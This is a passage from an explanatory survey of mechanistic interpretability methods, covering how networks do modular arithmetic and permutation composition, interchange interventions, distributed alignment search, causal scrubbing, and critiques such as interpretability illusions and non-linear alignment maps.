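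Other studies could misread a figure like the 75 per cent. Someone who knew only about the clock might have accepted it as support for the clock and put the rest down to noise.

The network with fixed attention also had three extra circles that were well suited to the pairs the main circles handled badly, but they had little influence on the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles are left over from an earlier stage of training.

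Zhong and colleagues adjusted how much the attention weights could vary and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that used the pizza algorithm and those that used the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more variation before they used the clock algorithm. These two algorithms do not account for most of the trained networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 12 per cent or less of those with two to four layers. In other networks the embedded numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

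*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, as the clock algorithm for addition does, when the numbers are arranged as successive powers of a single number. In the order researchers had used before, networks that multiply modulo a prime seem to use nearly every frequency, which led researchers to think that they work quite differently from networks that add. The new order turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. The choice of variables mattered in the same way for Othello-GPT, where linear probes failed for black and white but worked for "mine" and "yours".

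The tests for clocks and pizzas require researchers to know both algorithms already. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether internal activations differ more between the two networks than among variants of the same network. They tried this on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

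### Two explanations of one network

Researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network computes. The network receives two of the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and must output the permutation that results from performing them in succession. It is simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that it multiplies matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Writing $\rho(a)$ for the matrix of $a$, the proposed algorithm looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

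$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The network they studied mostly used the standard representation, which represents each permutation as a 4 by 4 matrix. The trace of that matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of objects it sends to the same position as the right answer does, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 2.

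Scores of this kind and those from a simpler representation, which records whether a permutation is odd or even, together explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the neurons' activations with the calculated entries of $\rho(ab)$ lowered the loss by 70 per cent, and ablating the standard representation's part of $\rho(ab)$ destroyed performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found that each neuron's input from either permutation takes only a few distinct values. For example, all permutations that move object 1 to position 3, which form a set called a coset, might give the same value. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the odd-or-even part.

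Suppose a neuron helps to check whether the combined permutation moves an object from position 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves the object from 1 to some position $j$, and the second moves an object to 5 from some position $k$. The combined permutation therefore moves 1 to 5 exactly when $j = k$. If positions 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can add the value of $j$ and subtract the value of $k$, and the total is zero only if $j = k$. When the neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves 1 to 5. ReLU discards negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to catch those cases. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and finishing positions identifies any permutation, so neurons of this kind are enough to do the task.

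Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions on 128 networks:

| Intervention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

These results all fit the coset account, in which the two inputs have to cancel and the sign of the total doesn't matter. Taking the absolute value even lowered the loss, from about 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. Stander and colleagues consider this strong evidence for cosets, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

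### Which tests separated the accounts

The match between the logits and the trace could not distinguish the two accounts. A network that counts how many cosets of this kind the right answer and a candidate share is counting the objects that both send to the same position. That count equals the trace plus 1, so its logits would match the trace too. The ablations could not distinguish the accounts either, because much the same weights are important under both.

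The interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction. A failed prediction can refute an account, but a successful one supports it only to the extent that rival accounts predict a different result.

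Wu and colleagues argue that both groups had described the individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation, each permutation of the objects shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A neuron's value for a position, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above, is how far one of these vectors extends along some fixed direction. The inputs are therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and built from entries of the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, all using the same direction. The sum of their outputs gives each candidate a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

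This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

### Proofs of accuracy

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a proof about the network's accuracy, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced for networks that find the largest of four numbers. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which requires no understanding at all. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof:

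1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network still gives the right answer. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so step 2 takes a single run of the idealised network.

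Across 100 networks, these proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it does not specify how the ReLU neurons multiply.

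Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a good guarantee and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, the neurons did not share a direction, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks matched the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so without the proofs the researchers might have believed that they understood them all.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the estimates in step 3 may be too pessimistic and someone else could turn the same informal explanation into a better proof. The coset account, for example, is partly right even though its guarantee is zero.

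### Training language models to have small circuits

Each of these networks does a single task that mathematicians already understand. Language models have no known formula to compare with, and their circuits tend to be large and entangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to read by forcing most of the weights throughout the model to zero during training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which leaves fewer paths to trace.

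They pruned these sparse models and ordinary dense ones to the smallest circuits that could still do a set of simple tasks. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Both kinds of model predicted text about equally well, so the smaller circuits do not simply reflect lower capability. More accurate circuits needed more connections. Ablating only the components in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

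Researchers can sometimes explain even single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this on sparse models, including one trained on computer code, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. A weight can still take part in several circuits, so its role may differ between tasks.

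A sparse model, which lacks most of the usual connections, has less language ability than it could otherwise have, so it cannot replace the dense models that companies deploy. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, using linear maps called bridges to convert the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. They trained the pair so that text prediction still works when a computation passes through some layers of each model. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one, although the explanation would apply to the dense model only as far as the bridges are accurate.

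## A network that compares two pairs of objects

Researchers can compare rival accounts more strictly than they did for the permutation network if they write each account as an algorithm with named variables. They can then change one variable in the algorithm, change the matching part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to a network that solves a puzzle that psychologists use to study relational reasoning.

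In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a list of random numbers. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three layers of ReLU neurons on this task. It made no mistakes, even on objects absent from its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers.

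### Swapping one variable by hand

The obvious algorithm for objects $w, x, y, z$ has two intermediate variables:

$$L = (w = x), \qquad R = (y = z), \qquad \text{output} = (L = R)$$

A rival algorithm stores only the first object, $w$, and does all the comparing in one final step. Both always give the right answer.

An interchange intervention can show which one the network resembles. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs both, takes the value of one variable from the source run, puts it into the base run and lets the rest of the computation continue. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B), for which $L$ and $R$ are both true and the output is true. In the source (C, D, E, E), $L$ is false. With that value in the base run, $L$ is false and $R$ is still true, so the output becomes false. The rival algorithm makes the same prediction, because putting C in place of the first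 A gives (C, A, B, B). A different source separates them:

| Source | Output after swapping $L$ | Output after swapping the first object |
|---|---|---|
| (C, D, E, E) | false | false |
| (C, C, D, E) | true | false |

In the second row, $L$ is true in both base and source, so swapping it changes nothing, even though every object in the source is different.

An interchange intervention on the network is activation patching used to test a prediction. The experimenter patches the activations that are supposed to carry $L$ and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.

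If the two agree for every possible intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Let $\mathcal N$ be the network, $\mathcal A$ the algorithm, and $\tau$ a function that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathcal N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For hierarchical equality, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent.

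### Learning where a variable is

All this assumes that the experimenter knows which activations carry $L$. Trying out groups of neurons can fail even when the algorithm is right, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Rounded to two decimals, its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers true if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose $h_1$ is supposed to carry $p$. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping $p$ should make the answer true. But the source gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and the base gives $h_2 = 0.94$, which add up to only 1.54, so the network answers false.

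The error was only in the choice of neuron, not in the hypothesis about the algorithm. The activations of the two hidden neurons are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes $p$ and $q$. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden layer reaches its state for (1, 1), and the network outputs true.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Let $R_\theta$ be the rotation matrix and $D$ a matrix that keeps a chosen number of coordinates and sets the others to zero. The patched activation is

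$$h' = R_\theta^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R_\theta h_{\text{base}} + D\,R_\theta h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The network continues its forward pass from $h'$, and gradient descent adjusts $R_\theta$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Here are the results for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions for each variable. The last column gives the best result from a search over groups of neurons:

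| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Neuron groups, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ and $R$ | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| $L$ only | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| First object | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

The first layer behaves as if it held the two equalities, and no rotation made it behave as if it held the first object. These results come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotations, but later researchers found the same pattern on held-out pairs.

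A subspace that appears to encode $L$ might instead contain something simpler, such as separate copies of $w$ and $x$ that later layers compare. Geiger and colleagues therefore learned a second rotation inside the subspace to test whether part of it encoded the identity of $w$. Accuracy was 51 per cent, so the subspace seems to encode only whether the objects match.

The same check changed their conclusion about BERT, a language model from Google that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the sentences differ only in "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace of layer 9 that passed every swap for the variable "the first word entails the second", but they could also recover a word's identity from that subspace with 98 per cent accuracy. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which the perfect score on the swaps had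 not revealed.

They also tried the method on untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small ones. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has so many directions that some happen to do what the algorithm requires.

The experimenter still has to choose a layer and the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the size too. Finding the location still takes a lot of computation, and *PLOT* (2026) tries to narrow the search by first matching the effects of interventions on variables with those of interventions at candidate sites. Researchers continue to use the method on much larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses it to study how Meta's language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

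### Scrubbing everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant

An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables and leaves the rest of the network alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that puts the whole hypothesis to the test at once. The hypothesis states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of an algorithm, and by implication which parts don't matter. The experimenter then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference:

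- A part that supposedly carries a variable gets its activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- A part that supposedly doesn't matter gets its activation from any random input.

The procedure starts at the output and repeats for every part that feeds into it, back to the input. In the equality network, suppose the hypothesis is that one subspace carries $L$, another carries $R$ and the rest is irrelevant. For the input (A, A, B, B), the first subspace could get its activation from (C, C, D, E), the second from (F, G, H, H), and the rest from any input. If the network still answers correctly, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis predicts that the output stays the same, whereas in an interchange intervention it can also predict that the output changes.

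Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The broadest hypothesis was that three attention heads pass all the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scrubbing under this hypothesis preserved 93 per cent of performance. Adding an account of how the first two heads work reduced this to 88 per cent, adding an account of the third head instead reduced it to 84 per cent, and adding both reduced it to 72 per cent.

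A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. The score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because 93 per cent for a vague claim may reflect less understanding than 72 per cent for a precise one. Redwood Research also concedes that the method can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, because it checks whether inputs that are equivalent under the proposed algorithm are interchangeable in the network, but not how the network encodes each value.

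### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search looks for any direction along which swaps have the right effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that the network may never use the direction the method finds. For a swap to work, the activation along the direction must differ between base and source, and changing it must be able to change the output. A single direction can have both properties by combining two unrelated directions that have one each.

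Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second is 0 on every input, although later layers would change their answer if it ever became negative. This direction is dormant. The base activation is (1, 0) and the source activation is (−1, 0). Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

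$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)v = (1,0) - \sqrt2\,v = (0,-1)$$

The second number is now −1, and the answer changes exactly as if the network had read $L$ from this place. Swapping only the first number would give (−1, 0), which later layers treat like (1, 0). Swapping only the second would change nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. The patch therefore turns a difference the network ignores into a signal that does not normally occur in it.

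Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where some heads signal the position of the repeated name and later heads use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and contributes little to the circuit. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

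| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right answer, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence anything by itself. Patching the entire MLP, which includes this direction, slightly strengthens that preference. The researchers evaluated the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

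The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, although "disconnected" is less clear-cut there. Every direction in the stream affects some later head, so the researchers counted only what the three main name movers read. The residual-stream direction also closely resembles the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names.

They found similar illusory directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that rank-one fact edits are approximately equivalent to intervening along a single direction, which would explain why such edits also work in layers that don't store the fact.

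Alternatively, the MLP might really contain two representations of name position whose effects cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could happen somewhere. But they expect to find such directions in practically every MLP between two communicating parts of a model, and they think it implausible that all of these MLPs contain cancelling pairs.

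### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue mainly that a direction the network really uses can also have a disconnected part. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary across inputs, and these need not line up with the directions that later layers read.

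They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$ again. The third number carries the signal, since patching it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8, so the test would classify an obviously good direction as illusory.

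This calculation is weaker than it looks because it uses the remainder at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the same happens with the illusory direction in this network. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and removing the disconnected part of almost any direction leaves that one. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this simple, and the general argument can't rely on this example.

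Wu and colleagues make more concrete objections to the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, and they would count this as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the measure shows a fall of about 50 per cent even though the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently shifts half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

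The criticism seems right about the factual experiments. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of prompts only has to match an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and any model may have many such directions.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The two groups agree about where the position signal is, but disagree about what to call a direction that works even though it isn't there for that purpose. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticised.

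### Activations that never occur naturally

In the two-number example, the patch produced (0, −1), a state that no input leads to. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patches commonly produce such states. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three popular methods, including Boundless DAS, produced activations that diverged from natural ones in real language models.

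The divergence does no harm if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It can also be harmless in directions they use. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, a patch can combine a 5 with a value that normally accompanies a 2 without affecting their output.

It misleads when the unnatural state activates something that is silent on natural inputs. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer receives four numbers, and the network answers "A" if the layer's three neurons have a positive total. One neuron computes

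$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron gives 0 for all four. A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's output to 0.5. The other two neurons, which normally signal A, stay at 0. The answer changes to A, as intended, but through a neuron that the network doesn't use to recognise real members of A.

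The change may also show up only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the example, the same patch gave A for weak signals and an unrelated class C for stronger ones, even though those stronger signals would not have produced C by themselves. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would have missed the change, and nobody can test every context.

Their remedy is to train the alignment to produce natural-looking activations. For each swap, they take natural inputs whose variables already have the values that the patched run is supposed to have, and average their activations to get a target $h^*$. They then add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation $h'$ and this target:

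$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{behaviour}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert h' - h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h^*)\right)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On a Llama-based model, a small $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they replaced the behavioural loss with a version of the penalty applied only to the directions that carry variables. The divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned rotation transferred better to classes left out of training.

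The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergence because Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. The only evidence that the penalty improves transfer comes from the synthetic task.

### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one, and a network might well store a variable along a curve. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, an algorithm can match a network that has nothing to do with it. Their theorem guarantees a perfect match under five assumptions:

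- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input leaves its own trace, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, much as a powerful probe might compute an Othello board from a record of the moves.

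Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks to test whether such maps can be learned in practice. On hierarchical equality, rotations again worked well in the first layer and poorly in the third. The more powerful maps gave near-perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the apparent location of $L$ and $R$ depended on the kind of map. With the most powerful maps, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even for untrained networks, which can't do the task and therefore don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

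The result was even clearer for Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, with copies saved throughout training. On the indirect-object task, the nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to have learned the task.

Testing on new data gives some protection against false alignments. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear maps failed, which suggests that they had partly memorised how to handle particular names. But the maps for the untrained equality networks worked on held-out pairs, so passing such a test doesn't prove that an alignment is real.

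### What linear maps repair, and what they assume

Restricting the map to rotations blocks the construction in the theorem. A rotation can change the coordinates used to describe the activations, but it can't look up an input or compute an answer. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently complex nonlinear map scored nearly 100 per cent from the start.

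Using a linear map assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, a variable may score low even though the network stores it in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have independent reasons to expect linear storage.

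Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They describe alignments that combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. This is more general than the illusion in GPT-2's MLP because neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The network may use both, but not together. They proved that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever the two directions exist and the first separates the inputs cleanly enough. Unlike a rotation, such a map can stretch a small difference between inputs until it pushes the output across a boundary. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

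To show that this happens in practice, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb in a Pythia model. Swapping "the man" for "the woman" made the model lean towards "are" instead of "is". No competent model of English follows such a rule, so the alignment must be spurious.

In their other case, Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99 per cent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the swaps worked when the researchers also allowed a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates.

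They then moved activations to points across that two-dimensional plane and recorded the answers. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. The Pythia model does use whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and for that feature, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb. In further tests on Llama, the same kind of map could make the carry variable shift answers by amounts other than 10, and such shifts have nothing to do with carrying.

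Finally, they removed the two dimensions from Llama. Its accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so addition hardly depends on them. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, but successful swaps alone would have given no reason to run this test.

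## Systems whose workings are known in advance

Exposing the false alignments in Pythia and Llama took several further experiments because nobody knows in advance how a language model works. Researchers can check a method more directly on a system they already understand. The group that developed multi-lesion analysis tested it on a ten-neuron network they had built by hand. If a method fails such a test, there is little reason to trust it on a system that nobody understands, unless something peculiar to the test system caused the failure. Passing the test is reassuring only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

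### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Textbooks explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder.

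Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing its input high, which leaves it permanently on. They then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall and checked whether the chip drew the first frame. About 1,565 lesions had no effect on any game, and 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one.

Each of those 186 transistors belongs to a simple circuit that any program can use, although someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were specialised "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that only Pitfall adds two large numbers before its first frame. Damage to the part of the adder that handles large sums would then stop Pitfall and spare the other games, even though most programs eventually need that part.

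The experiment was sound in that the damage did stop the game. The mistake is to describe a part by the behaviour that fails without it, when the experimenter has tried only three behaviours and each uses many operations. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned much more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The test also ended at the first frame, so some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors may matter later in a game. A transistor that is stuck on may also do harm that a missing one would not.

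Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present has a direct role in setting that brightness. Summarising the activity of all transistors in six signals did recover the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but knowing these two does not explain how the chip computes anything.

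Unlike a chip, a brain is noisy, highly parallel and the product of evolution, so methods that fail on a chip could still work on a brain. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can check every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

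Researchers have tested two strategies for finding a mechanism. One is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did with name completion in GPT-2. The other is to write down an algorithm first and then look for its variables in the network, as Geiger and colleagues did with hierarchical equality.

For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of parts and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activations. Often more than one gate fits. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.3 counts as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Either label is valid if the later neurons can be labelled to match.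 Each circuit had about 536 complete sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

For the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. They found 159 ways to locate the formulas' variables in the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including several for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, probably because fewer neurons were left over, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

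The circuit-first counts are less alarming than they look, because the test checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers. It can therefore count both a circuit and a larger one that contains it. It does not check whether the circuit and the network respond alike to damage, which Wang and colleagues called completeness. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few cases could expose a wrong explanation. But even with a test based on interventions, 159 algorithm-first explanations passed. Richer data did not remove the problem either. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

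### Stricter tests, or explanations judged by use

One response is to set stricter criteria for an explanation. Choosing the simplest candidate did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, so that anyone who leaves a part out has to show that it has no causal role. They also favour combining several kinds of test, as biologists do.

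The other response is that an explanation need not be unique if it serves its purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues similarly defended their alignments against the charge of illusion by pointing out that the alignments did predict and control the model's output.

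The strength of this defence depends on what the explanation is used for. Two explanations that predict the same answers on ordinary inputs may predict different results after damage or retraining. That difference matters little to someone who only wants to change a model's answer, but more to someone who wants to remove a fact permanently.

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an explanation, so they don't have to choose one. Besides the sorting and counting networks, they tried their method on name completion in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits, and that the circuit stays much the same across sizes within a family. The similarity scores were consistent with this, at 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to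 a larger one. But the method makes variants of a model by altering components outside its known circuit, so someone must already have found a good circuit.

### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights is also known to have learned nothing, so if a method finds a learned mechanism in it, the finding is false.

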